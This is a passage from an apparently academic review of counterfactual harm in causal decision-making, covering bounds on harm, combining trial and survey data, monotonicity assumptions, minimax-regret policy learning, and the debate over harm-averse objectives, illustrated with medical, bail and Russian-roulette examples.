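4. Check whether the equations have a solution. If they do, the loss is additive, and the solution gives the weights needed to estimate differences between policies. If they don't, the loss is not additive.

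Repeating the check without the intercept terms shows whether the expected loss itself is identifiable. Repeating it with only the weights on each action's own outcome shows whether the loss is factual. In the case with eight loss values, an analyst can choose four freely if the loss must be factual, six if the expected loss must be identifiable, and seven if only differences in expected loss must be identifiable.

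The bail example has 24 equations and 26 unknowns. If detention always prevents crime, we can drop the combinations in which a detained person commits a crime, which leaves 12 equations. Ruling out combinations makes the test easier to pass, and under monotonicity every loss with a binary outcome passes. The number of equations grows exponentially with the number of actions, so 20 actions with binary outcomes would require about 21 million equations.

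Earlier work had solved part of this problem. Li and Pearl (2019), in *Unit Selection Based on Counterfactual Logic*, study which customers a phone company should offer a discount. In a simulated example, the average payoff from making the offer depends on how each customer would respond:

| Customer | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stays only with the offer | $100 |
| Stays either way | −$60 |
| Leaves either way | $0 |
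| Leaves because of the offer | −$140 |

A trial determines the average payoff if monotonicity holds or if the payoffs satisfy gain equality. Gain equality means that the payoffs for the two customer types whose behaviour the offer changes add up to the same total as the payoffs for the other two types. Koch and Imai show that gain equality is also necessary for identifying an action's average payoff if there are no restrictions on how customers respond. Comparing actions requires a weaker condition. For example, regret violates gain equality both for treating and for not treating, but the violations cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, so a trial can still determine the difference.

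Li and Pearl's later paper on the vaccine trial also includes an algorithm for more than two actions or outcomes. It takes experimental results and repeatedly replaces groups of counterfactual terms with probabilities from the trial, until no counterfactual terms remain or no more can be replaced. The linear equations don't require experimental results, and they also cover objectives for which only differences are identifiable.

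A decision is sometimes possible even when the payoffs fail the test. The phone company's payoffs violate gain equality, since 100 − 140 = −40 and −60 + 0 = −60. In one group of customers, about 75% stay if they receive the offer and 50% stay without it. In another, about 25% stay with the offer and 15% without it. A simple A/B comparison favours the first group, because the offer raises retention by 25 points there and by 10 in the second.

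Let q be the unknown share of a group's customers who leave because of the offer. The average payoff is −5 + 20q dollars in the first group, where q is at most 0.25, and 1 + 20q dollars in the second, where q is at most 0.15. The offer earns between −$5 and $0 per customer in the first group and between $1 and $4 in the second, so the company should choose the second group whatever q is in each group. The ranges are narrow because the payoffs miss gain equality by only $20. *Epsilon-Identifiability of Causal Quantities* (2023) extends gain equality to payoffs that nearly satisfy it, and notes that decision-makers often need to know only whether the total is a gain or a loss.

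## Bounds on harm and the assumptions that narrow them

Even when harm isn't identifiable, the data may be enough for a decision, as they were for the phone company. We find the lowest and highest values of h that fit the data, then check whether the best decision is the same across the whole range.

Let p₁ be the survival rate if everyone gets the treatment and p₀ the rate if nobody does. A trial estimates both, and so do ordinary records under strong ignorability. When the outcome has two values, harm must satisfy:

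max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

The upper bound holds because a patient whom the treatment kills would survive without it and die with it. The share of such patients therefore can't exceed the share who would survive without treatment or the share who would die with it. The lower bound is above zero only if the treatment reduces survival overall. If it reduces survival by 10 percentage points, for example, it must kill at least 10% of patients. Survival rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without it give a range of 0 to 0.2, as in the table with the free number h.

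These are Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how often two events can coincide when we know only how often each one happens. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) uses linear programming to derive sharp bounds of this kind, meaning bounds that can't be tightened without more data or assumptions.

Similar bounds apply to incidents that have already happened. Suppose there is no confounding and an action raises the incident rate from 10% to 25%. At most 10 of every 25 incidents would have happened anyway, so the action caused at least 60% of them. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubling of risk before holding someone responsible. A risk ratio above 2 guarantees that the action more likely than not caused a given incident. But a ratio below 2 doesn't mean the action probably wasn't the cause, because the upper bound on the probability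 that it was is usually 100%.

### The largest penalty the data can support

An agent with harm aversion λ scores treatment at 0.8 − λh and no treatment at 0.5, so treatment is better if λh is below 0.3. Since h is at most 0.2, treatment is better at every possible h if λ is below 1.5. A trial is therefore enough to justify treatment for anyone who counts a death caused by the treatment as less than 2.5 times as important as a life saved by it.

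When λ is above 1.5, the data no longer determine whether treatment is better. At λ = 2, the score for treatment could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and treatment is better only if h is below 0.15.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, give the general rule that the largest λ for which the data justify treatment is the average effect divided by the upper bound on harm, here 0.3 / 0.2. They emphasise that making a decision is easier than identifying h, though critics of harm-averse rules tend to treat the two as the same problem. The data could rule out treatment only if the lower bound on harm were above zero. Here it is zero, so no penalty is large enough to rule it out.

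### How covariates tighten the bounds

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies the bounds separately to patients with different covariates and then averages them. With m(a, x) again standing for the average outcome under action a among patients with covariates x, the result is:

E[max{0, m(0, X) − m(1, X)}] ≤ h ≤ E[min{m(0, X), 1 − m(1, X)}]

Sometimes this fixes harm exactly. Suppose doctors can tell apart two equal groups of patients. Without treatment, everyone in the first group survives and everyone in the second dies. Overall survival is still 50% untreated and 80% treated. If all the deaths under treatment are in the first group, the treatment killed everyone who died, so h = 0.2. If they are all in the second group, those patients would have died anyway, so h = 0.

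Kallus proves that harm is identifiable only in cases like this, where the outcome under at least one of the two actions is certain for almost every value of the covariates. Less predictive covariates can still narrow the range:

| | Survival untreated | Survival treated | Lowest harm | Highest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases (half) | 90% | 95% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Severe cases (half) | 10% | 65% | 0 | 0.10 |
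| All cases, ignoring severity | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0.20 |

Recording severity cuts the upper bound from 0.2 to 0.075, the average of 0.05 and 0.10. The data now justify treating everyone for any λ below 4.

Not every covariate narrows the bounds. The upper bound falls only if untreated survival is lower than the treated death rate in some groups and higher in others. If untreated survival were 70% in mild cases and 30% in severe ones, and the treated death rates were 10% and 30%, the upper bound would stay at 0.2. The lower bound rises only if the treatment reduces average survival in some group, which already gives a harm-averse doctor good reason not to treat that group.

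To estimate the bounds from a finite file, an analyst could fit an outcome model, insert its predictions into the formula and average. But errors in the model would then carry straight over into the bounds. Kallus uses a method related to doubly robust estimation:

1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, use the others to estimate the propensities, the outcome model and which of the two limits is smaller for each patient.
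2. Use these estimates to calculate a corrected score for each patient in the part left out.
3. Average the scores over all patients, and use their spread to calculate a confidence interval.

Picking the wrong limit for some patients makes the estimated upper bound too high, because the wrong choice in a minimum is always the larger number. It likewise makes the lower bound too low. The range is then wider than necessary but still valid if either the propensities or the outcome model is right. In a trial, the analyst knows the propensities.

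In a simulation, Kallus made the covariates gradually more predictive, and the bounds on harm narrowed from 0 and 0.5 to a single value, 0.25. Real covariates may help much less. He also analysed a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling, and recorded whether they found work within six months. The covariates were not very informative, but they raised some lower bounds above zero. One of these was for switching people from private to public counselling, which had a slightly positive average effect. The bottom of the confidence interval was also above zero, so some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling.

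### Adding records of what people choose

A trial and a set of ordinary records can together reveal more about harm than either does alone. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show this with an invented drug for a deadly disease. A trial finds the same average effect in men and women. After approval, a survey finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug, but that their outcomes differ:

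| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial:** survive with the drug | 49% | 48.9% |
| **Trial:** survive without it | 21% | 21% |
| **Survey:** took it and lived | 49% | 18.9% |
| **Survey:** took it and died | 21% | 51.1% |
| **Survey:** avoided it and lived | 21% | 21% |
| **Survey:** avoided it and died | 9% | 9% |

Based on the trial alone, harm could be anywhere from 0 to 21% in each sex. Mueller and Pearl conclude that it is exactly 21% in men and 0 in women. Comparing the rows confirms their figures.

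If every man took the drug, 49% would survive. The men who chose the drug and lived already make up that 49%, so none of the men who avoided it would have survived on it. But 21% of men avoided it and lived, and the drug would have killed all of them. If no man took the drug, 21% would survive. The avoiders who lived already make up that 21%, so none of the men who took the drug would have lived without it. The drug would therefore harm exactly 21% of men.

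If every woman took the drug, 48.9% would survive. Those who actually took it and survived make up only 18.9% of all women, so the other 30% must come from the avoiders. Avoiders are 30% of women, so all of them would have survived on the drug. As with the men, nobody who took the drug would have survived without it. The drug therefore harms no women.

Mueller and Pearl describe a man as having a 21% chance of dying because of the drug. All the men at risk are ones who avoid the drug when they have a choice, so it killed no men in the survey. If men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but if doctors treat every man, 49% do, a loss of 21 points. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, prove that an average effect of this kind is a lower bound on harm, so the lower bound here is 21%.

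In general, let s be the survival rate among people who choose for themselves. The bounds from combined data are:

- **Harm is at least** the largest of 0, p₀ − p₁, s − p₁ and p₀ − s.
- **Harm is at most** the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₁, P(A = 1, Y = 0) + P(A = 0, Y = 1), and p₀ − p₁ + P(A = 1, Y = 1) + P(A = 0, Y = 0).

For men, s − p₁ = 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 and p₀ = 0.21, so the bounds meet. For women, the last expression is 0.21 − 0.489 + 0.189 + 0.09 = 0.

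The survey is useful because of confounding, which is usually a problem. If people's choices were unrelated to their potential outcomes, the survey would reproduce the trial's survival rates and would not tighten the bounds.

### What links a trial to a survey

The calculation assumes consistency, which means that someone who chooses the drug has the same outcome as they would if a trial had assigned it to them. Formally, Y = Y(A) in both data sets. The calculation also assumes that the trial and the survey represent the same population.

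Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that medical experts rarely rely on the assumption that patients in a trial are like patients outside it and respond to treatment in the same way. Trials recruit patients by strict health criteria, and the hopes and fears that come with taking part can affect how patients respond. Sarvet and Stensrud add that anyone who uses the results later must also assume that people's choices are still related to their outcomes in the same way as when the researchers collected the data.

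The data provide a partial check. For example, the share of people who took the drug and died can't exceed the trial's death rate with the drug. Among women both figures are 51.1%, so the data only just pass. Mueller and Pearl chose 489 survivors per 1,000 treated women, instead of the men's 490, to get a clean answer. With 490, the trial's death rate would be 51.0%, and the two data sets would contradict each other.

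Real data are unlikely to give a single value for harm. If 52% of men had survived on the drug in the trial, harm would be between 18% and 21%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, about 3 points either way for a survival rate of 49% among 1,000 people.

Even so, modestly narrower bounds can be enough for a decision. Watson and Beckers keep the men's trial results but change the survey, so that 28% of people took the drug and lived, 42% took it and died, 14% avoided it and lived, and 16% avoided it and died. The upper bound on harm falls only from 0.21 to 0.16, which raises the largest justified λ from 1.33 to 1.75. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, use another variation to show that adding a survey can still leave harm unidentified. Watson and Beckers calculate that those data justify treatment for any λ up to 2.33, which includes the λ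 = 2 used in Dawid and Senn's own example.

### Assumptions that pick a single value

An analyst who needs one number can assume how the two potential outcomes go together. In the original example, with survival rates of 80% and 50%, three common choices cover the whole range:

| Assumption | Harm | Benefit | Treatment is better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: the treatment kills nobody | 0 | 0.3 | Any value |
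| Independence: Y(1) and Y(0) are unrelated | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Opposite extreme: everyone who dies on the treatment would have lived without it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The trial can't rule out any of these, since all three values fit its results. In general, a trial can refute monotonicity only if survival is lower with the treatment, either overall or in some group of patients.

More detailed data can refute the other two. When we split the patients into mild and severe cases above, the upper bound on harm was 0.075, which rules out 0.1 and 0.2. The potential outcomes could still be independent within each severity group, which would make the harm 0.04. An analyst who assumes independence must therefore say which covariates it is conditional on. A hidden trait that helps patients survive with or without treatment would reduce the harm further.

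Combining a trial with a survey gives a stronger test of monotonicity. If a drug never harms anyone, survival among people who choose for themselves whether to take it must lie between the trial's two survival rates. Tian and Pearl prove that any data that pass this test are compatible with monotonicity. In Mueller and Pearl's example, 70% of men in the survey survive, outside the trial's range of 21% to 49%, so the drug must harm some men. Among women, 39.9% survive, which is consistent with the drug harming none of them.

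Passing the monotonicity test doesn't prove that a drug is harmless. Watson and Beckers' data also pass, but they are compatible with harm of up to 16%. Data confirm monotonicity only when the upper bound on harm is zero, as it is for the women. Otherwise, support for monotonicity has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works.

### A weaker form of monotonicity

Watson and Beckers propose an alternative for outcomes that involve real chance, so that two patients who are identical in every respect could still fare differently. Their stochastic monotonicity requires only that the treatment never lowers anyone's probability of survival. It doesn't fix the harm, but it lowers the upper bound. For a trial without covariates, their formulas reduce to:

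h ≤ p₀(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₁ + p₀)

With survival rates of 80% and 50%, the assumption lowers the upper bound from 0.2 to about 0.14 and raises the largest justified λ from 1.5 to 2.1. In the paper's own example, it raises the largest λ from 1.75 to 2.44. The test that can refute ordinary monotonicity also applies to this assumption, but in both cases passing the test doesn't show that the assumption is true.

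Under this approach, "harm" includes bad luck. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival with or without a drug. The model draws each patient's two outcomes independently, so 25% of patients die with the drug and live without it, and they count as harmed. Watson and Beckers note that a λ chosen with deterministic models in mind is therefore stricter than intended, and suggest using the harm from an ineffective treatment as a reference point when choosing λ.

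### Outcomes on a scale

For outcomes such as survival time, analysts usually get a single answer by assuming that patients keep their rank, as in one of the two models of Alice's drug trial. They can then calculate the expected harm by comparing the two distributions one percentile at a time.

In the earlier example, untreated patients live one or four years and treated patients two or eight, with equal probability. If patients keep their rank, everyone gains and the harm is zero. If the ranks flip, half the patients live two years instead of four, so the expected harm is one year per patient. If the two survival times are independent, it is half a year.

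When utility is the outcome itself, assuming that ranks never change gives the lowest expected harm compatible with the two outcome distributions, and assuming that they reverse gives the highest. So an auditor who makes the first assumption is choosing the answer most favourable to the system. A trial without covariates can't refute that assumption, because any two distributions are compatible with it.

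Machine-learning researchers often build a similar assumption into the structure of their models. Chen and Du study triangular monotonic models, in which the variables have a known causal order and each one always rises, or always falls, with its own noise term when its causes are held fixed. If the noise terms are independent, the distribution of the data determines every counterfactual. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) uses an invertible process for images. A neural network converts an image into noise, then back into an image while a classifier steers it towards a different label.

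An invertible model gives a definite answer for each case, but that isn't evidence that the answer is right. The model that keeps Alice's rank and the one that flips it are both invertible and fit the trial data equally well. Engineers who can rerun a program with the same random draws have more direct evidence, but such evidence is rarely available when the cases are people.

### Why monotonicity makes every loss additive

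Monotonicity also removes the obstacle that kept courts and hospitals from estimating some counterfactual losses, which was that those losses were not additive. Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual loss is additive if outcomes are binary and the actions can be ordered so that no one does worse under a later action.

With two actions, the troublesome term was the product Y(0)Y(1). Under monotonicity, anyone who survives untreated also survives treated, so this product equals Y(0), and an analyst can estimate its average. With K actions, a person's outcomes are failures up to some point in the order and successes after it. Only K + 1 patterns are therefore possible, instead of 2ᴷ, and the success rates of the individual actions determine how common each pattern is.

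In the bail example, the court knew only that supervision would prevent crimes by between 15% and 30% of arrestees. If supervision never causes anyone to commit a crime, that share is exactly 85% − 70% = 15%. With the 0.1 penalty for a preventable crime, the expected loss is 0.315 for release and 0.32 for supervision, so release is slightly better.

When the default is no treatment, monotonicity makes the harm-penalised utility estimable by setting the harm to zero. λ then no longer affects the decision, which limits how useful the result is to a harm-averse doctor.

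The result doesn't extend to outcomes with three or more levels. Suppose that without treatment, one patient would have poor health and another fair, and that with treatment, one would have fair health and the other good. Both may improve by one level, or one may improve by two levels while the other stays the same. Neither patient is worse off in either case, but a loss that treats large improvements differently from small ones would differ between the two cases.

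### Learning a policy from the worst case

If the data don't settle the decision and no assumption seems safe, an analyst can choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, develop methods for doing this when treatment can depend on a patient's covariates and saving a patient carries a different weight from killing one. If saving has weight 1, killing has weight 1 + λ, and treatment has no other drawback, the best rule is to treat patients with covariates x whenever the average effect in that group exceeds λ times the probability of harm.

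Since the harm is unknown, the method looks for the policy that could fall short of a comparison policy by the smallest amount. The comparison makes a big difference:

| Comparison policy | Harm used in the rule | Treat in the 80% v. 50% example if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Highest possible | 1.5 |
| The best policy, if the harm were known | Midpoint of the range | 3 |
| Treat everybody | Lowest possible | Any value |

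The middle row is called minimax regret. When λ = 2, the bounds alone don't determine whether to treat. If the doctor treats and h is 0.2, the score is 0.4 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.1. If the doctor doesn't treat and h is 0, the score is 0.5 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.3. Treating has the smaller worst-case loss, so a doctor using minimax regret would treat, whereas one who compares each policy with treating nobody would not. The data are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which comparison is appropriate. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider only policies that don't randomise, and note that randomising could reduce the worst-case regret.

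To learn a policy from data, the method first calculates doubly robust scores and estimates which bound on harm applies to each patient. It then searches a chosen class of policies, such as small decision trees, for the one with the best worst-case score. The learned policy's worst case can exceed that of the best policy in the class only by a provably limited amount. This gap depends on how easily the class can overfit the data, the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models, and mistakes about which bound applies. Simple classes are less prone to overfitting, but even their best policy may be poor.

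Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the pulmonary artery to diagnose heart problems. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. It was associated with an increase of 4.5 percentage points in the 30-day death rate (standard error 1.2 points), but some groups of patients appeared to benefit.

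The weight on killing a patient ranged from half to twice the weight on saving one. With equal weights, a simple rule based on predicted survival and do-not-resuscitate status catheterised only patients who had no do-not-resuscitate order and a predicted chance of surviving two months below 50%. As the weight on killing rose, the rule that used treating nobody as its comparison selected fewer patients and eventually none, while the minimax-regret rule changed less.

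They also learned decision-tree policies from ten clinical variables and calculated the worst case for each. Policies that catheterised almost nobody could fail to save up to 25% of patients, while policies that catheterised almost everybody could kill up to 30%. The difference between these figures is roughly the average effect, as expected, because benefit minus harm is identifiable. Both figures are worst-case bounds, not estimates of what the procedure does. They also depend on the researchers having measured every important confounder, because doctors had not chosen patients at random.

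## Whether objectives should depend on counterfactuals

In the catheterisation study, killing a patient could count up to twice as much as saving one. Some statisticians think decision-makers should always weight the two equally, so that only average survival matters, and that an objective should never depend on what would have happened to the same person under another action.

### Why harm might deserve extra weight

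The traditional argument for making objectives depend on counterfactuals comes from medicine. Doctors learn to "first, do no harm", and one reading of this principle is that killing a patient with a drug is worse than letting one die by withholding it. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* describes the "but for" test in American malpractice law. On one interpretation, a doctor is liable for a bad outcome only if it would not have happened without the doctor's actions.

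Koch and colleagues give an example involving bail. Suppose 6/7 of arrestees (86%) avoid rearrest if the judge imposes cash bail, and 5/6 (83%) avoid it if the judge releases them. If each person's two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of arrestees but causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to harm people through coercion might prefer release, even though rearrests would be slightly more common.

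A factual objective could also favour release if it included a fixed loss for imposing bail. But that loss would be the same whether bail caused the rearrest of 12% of arrestees or of nobody, because both possibilities are compatible with the two rearrest rates.

### Dawid's case against joint outcomes

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that causal inference can do without potential outcomes. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces Dawid's long dispute with Pearl to a disagreement about determinism. Pearl assumes that any probabilistic model can be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables. If a patient either takes a drug or doesn't, the added variable is the patient's type: saved by the drug, killed by it, certain to live either way, or certain to die either way. Dawid thinks that in many cases nothing in the world corresponds to such a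 variable. If so, there may be no fact about whether a patient who died on the drug would have lived without it.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn add that doctors don't need to know patients' types. Suppose 49% of patients with certain characteristics recover if treated and 21% recover if untreated. No rule based on the same information can achieve a higher recovery rate than treating all of them.

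Guessing at patients' types doesn't change this. The treatment may kill between 0% and 21% of these patients, but the recovery rates are the same in every case, so treating everyone maximises recoveries. Types would matter if doctors could identify them before treatment, but they would then be ordinary covariates.

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Their main ethical objection is that fewer patients recover whenever it leads to a different decision than their own approach does.

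The argument works if the goal is to maximise recoveries. But a harm-averse doctor knowingly accepts fewer recoveries to kill fewer people, so pointing out the lost recoveries doesn't show that the doctor is making a mistake. The objection that nobody can observe types is harder to answer, though it matters less when the best decision is the same across the whole range of possible harm, or when the objective is additive and so doesn't depend on how outcomes are paired.

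### Defining harm by average outcomes

Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative they call interventionist harm. A treatment causes interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. Roughly, a feature is relevant if doctors can measure it before treatment and know whether, on average, the treatment helps or hurts patients with that feature.

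By this definition, the treatment with the unforeseeable allergic reaction causes no harm, because it raises survival from 50% to 80%. If doctors could test for the allergy, giving the treatment to allergic patients would be harmful, since all of them would die if treated and half would survive without it.

Sarvet and Stensrud think this may fit medical ethics better than counterfactual harm does. When outcomes are uncertain, ethicists judge doctors by whether they followed a standard of due care. If trials show that two treatments have the same average results, a doctor can usually prescribe either without blame, even though some patients would have done better on the other.

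They also argue that the "but for" test may not require counterfactuals. Suppose a court holds a doctor liable only if the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it. The court can then check separately that the survival rate is 0% with the treatment and 100% without it. But a court that only requires causation to be more likely than not needs at least a lower bound on a counterfactual probability, which the doubling-of-risk rule provides.

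Sarvet and Stensrud's main warning is that if policy-makers maximise counterfactual utilities, "in general, more people will die". This is because a harm-averse policy minimises deaths subject to limits on how many people it kills and how many it fails to save. Such limits can't reduce the minimum number of deaths, and they often increase it. For example, if a treatment raises survival from 50% to 80% but kills a fifth of patients, a doctor with a harm aversion of λ = 2 withholds it, and 30 more patients in every 100 die.

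The doctor may reply that not all deaths are equally bad. But patients almost never learn how they would have fared under a different treatment decision, so nobody can directly observe whether the policy achieved its aim, whereas anyone can check a survival rate. This is a serious drawback for public policy, where the people affected may want evidence of some benefit in return for the extra deaths.

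### Can an analysis of averages miss harm?

Mueller and Pearl responded that decision-makers who ignore counterfactuals can overlook harm. In their example, the drug raised men's survival from 21% to 49% in a trial. An analyst who considers only this average effect would recommend the drug, although the survey showed that it would kill 21% of men.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, object that this comparison is unfair, because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. An analyst interested in averages can use it too, by treating what each man would choose as a covariate. The trial didn't record these choices, but comparing it with the survey gives the survival rates in each group:

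| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug (70%) | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it (30%) | 0% | 70% |

The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it, so it harms them by the interventionist definition as well. Both analysts would now advise doctors to ask each man what he would choose and to respect his answer.

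Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree in this way. We can prove from the data that a treatment kills somebody if and only if we can prove from the data that it raises average deaths, either overall or, when a survey is available, among those who would choose it or those who would avoid it. The proof uses the fact that the rise in average deaths equals the share of people killed minus the share saved. The result covers two treatments and two outcomes. It requires that the trial be randomised and comparable with the survey in the ways described earlier, and that everyone outside the trial get the treatment they intended to take.

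Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that supporters and critics of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". The qualification is needed because the theorem covers only whether any harm can be proved from the data. It doesn't cover the amount of harm, or decisions where harm is possible but unproven. For example, when survival rises from 50% to 80%, neither side can prove harm, but an analyst who gives harm extra weight (λ = 2) may still withhold a treatment that the other would give. The theorem therefore shows that an analysis of averages doesn't overlook provable harm, but it doesn't settle whether to give harm extra weight.

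Mueller and Pearl also compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they consider indispensable for analysing real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that mathematicians have often looked for proofs that avoid imaginary numbers. Either way, the analogy supports using counterfactuals as a tool for calculation, but it doesn't show that they belong in the objective.

### Two guns and two antidotes

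*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) tests harm aversion on a choice with an obvious answer. You have to play Russian roulette with a gun that has a 1/6 chance of killing you, but you may switch to one with a 1/7 chance. The objective gives 0.5 points if switching saves your life and subtracts 1 point if switching kills you, so it favours the status quo, as "do no harm" seems to require.

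| With the 1/6 gun | With the 1/7 gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Live | 30/42 | 0 |
| Die | Die | 1/42 | 0 |
| Die | Live | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Live | Die | 5/42 | −1 |

If the two outcomes are independent, the expected score for switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the objective favors keeping the deadlier gun. This would still be true with less unequal weights, as long as being killed by the switch counted more than 1.2 times as much as being saved by it.

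Gelman and Mikhaeil think the mistake is to treat the result of a spin as a fixed property of the player, as if some people were the kind who die with the second gun. They propose treating each person's outcome as random and averaging over the spin before comparing the guns. Everyone's chance of survival then rises from 5/6 to 6/7 with the safer gun, a gain of 1/42, so the score is 0.5 × 1/42 = +1/84 and the objective recommends switching. The original method would give the same score if the safer gun killed only people whom the other gun would also have killed.

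They contrast this with two antidotes for an otherwise fatal snakebite. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, statistically independent condition. Doctors can't test for either condition and must give everyone the same antidote.

The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but here they describe differences between people. Switching antidotes would kill a particular 5 in every 42 patients, whose genes would have let them survive on the old one. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore keep the score of −1/21, and the old antidote is the better choice under an objective with these weights. They suggest that someone might defend this choice the way people defend refusing to sacrifice one person to save others.

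Some cases contain both kinds of variation. Suppose a treatment never relieves the migraines of one group of headache patients but works with some probability for the others. An analyst could average over chance within each group and then apply the unequal weights to differences between the groups.

It isn't always clear which variation to average over. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it can arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, as with the snakebite, but the customers who would be lost have nothing relevant in common. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random. The choice depends on why the decision-maker cares about harm.

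Koch and colleagues raise two problems with this solution. First, it doesn't give a unique answer. If y₀ and y₁ are the outcomes with the 1/6 and 1/7 guns (1 for survival, 0 for death), we can write the score for switching as 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁). This matches the table whenever the outcomes are 0 or 1. But if we replace the outcomes with the survival probabilities, 5/6 and 6/7, the result is −1/21 again. So averaging first gives the sensible answer only if we choose a suitable formula.

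Second, the unequal weights don't affect the decision when averaging gives the sensible answer. If everyone has the same chances, the option with the higher survival rate scores best. The weights matter only when chances differ between people, as in the snakebite case.

### A cycle of three treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, find a different problem when there are three options. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cured without side effects). Using the ranks as utilities, all three options have the same expected utility:

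| Treatment | Outcomes, with their ranks | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Now suppose a hospital switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms.

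- **From none to strong antibiotics:** the half of patients who recover are better off than they would have been untreated. Some of the others may also be better off, because they would have died. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit, so the hospital switches.
- **From strong to weak antibiotics:** everyone who would have developed the more resistant disease does better on the weak drugs. Again between 1/2 and 2/3 benefit, so the hospital switches.
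- **From none to weak antibiotics:** between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients end up with multidrug-resistant disease when they would otherwise still have had latent tuberculosis. The hospital would never make this switch directly.

The hospital has therefore made two changes that satisfied its rule and ended up with a treatment that leaves at least two thirds of patients worse off than they would be with no treatment. These ranges cover every way of pairing the outcomes, so better data on individual patients would not remove the problem.

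The cycle arises because the rule counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Expected utility takes these differences into account and can't produce a cycle, but the ranking then depends on the utilities chosen. Sawant and Stensrud show that utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes make strong antibiotics the best option and no treatment the worst. Utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the ranking.

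A counterfactual objective can avoid cycles too, if it compares every option with the same fixed default and gives each a single score. Suppose the default is no treatment and the score is the share of patients who benefit minus the share harmed. Strong antibiotics score between 0 and 1/3, no treatment scores 0, and weak antibiotics score between −2/3 and −1/3. Each option has one true score within its range, so the options can't form a cycle. The hospital's rule could produce a cycle because its default changed after each switch.

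Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility also uses a fixed default, which prevents the cycle, and it takes account of how much worse off people are. However, if the ranks in this example are used as utilities, all three options have the same expected utility and only the default has zero harm, so a harm-averse agent prefers whichever option is the default.

Koch and colleagues argue that a doctor choosing one of three treatments should consider all three together rather than make three separate choices between pairs. The doctor can score each treatment using a patient's outcomes under all three, which always gives a transitive ranking. However, the ranking of two options can then depend on a third. In the bail example, the success rate of supervision determined whether detention ranked above release.

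### What the axioms settle

Critics also argue that counterfactual objectives are irrational in a technical sense. The standard theory of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms about preferences between risky prospects:

- **Completeness:** you can compare any two prospects.
- **Transitivity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- **Independence:** if you prefer A to B, you still do when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
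- **Continuity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A with a small enough chance of C to B.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that utilities that depend on unrealised outcomes violate the theory. If they are right, it should be possible to construct a "money pump", a series of trades that someone with such utilities accepts one by one but that leaves them worse off.

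Koch and colleagues reply that whether the axioms hold depends on how we describe the prospects. If a prospect is only a distribution of realised outcomes, harm-averse preferences can violate the axioms. But if it also includes the action taken and the outcomes under every other action, maximising an expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four. They prove this by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to prospects described in this second way.

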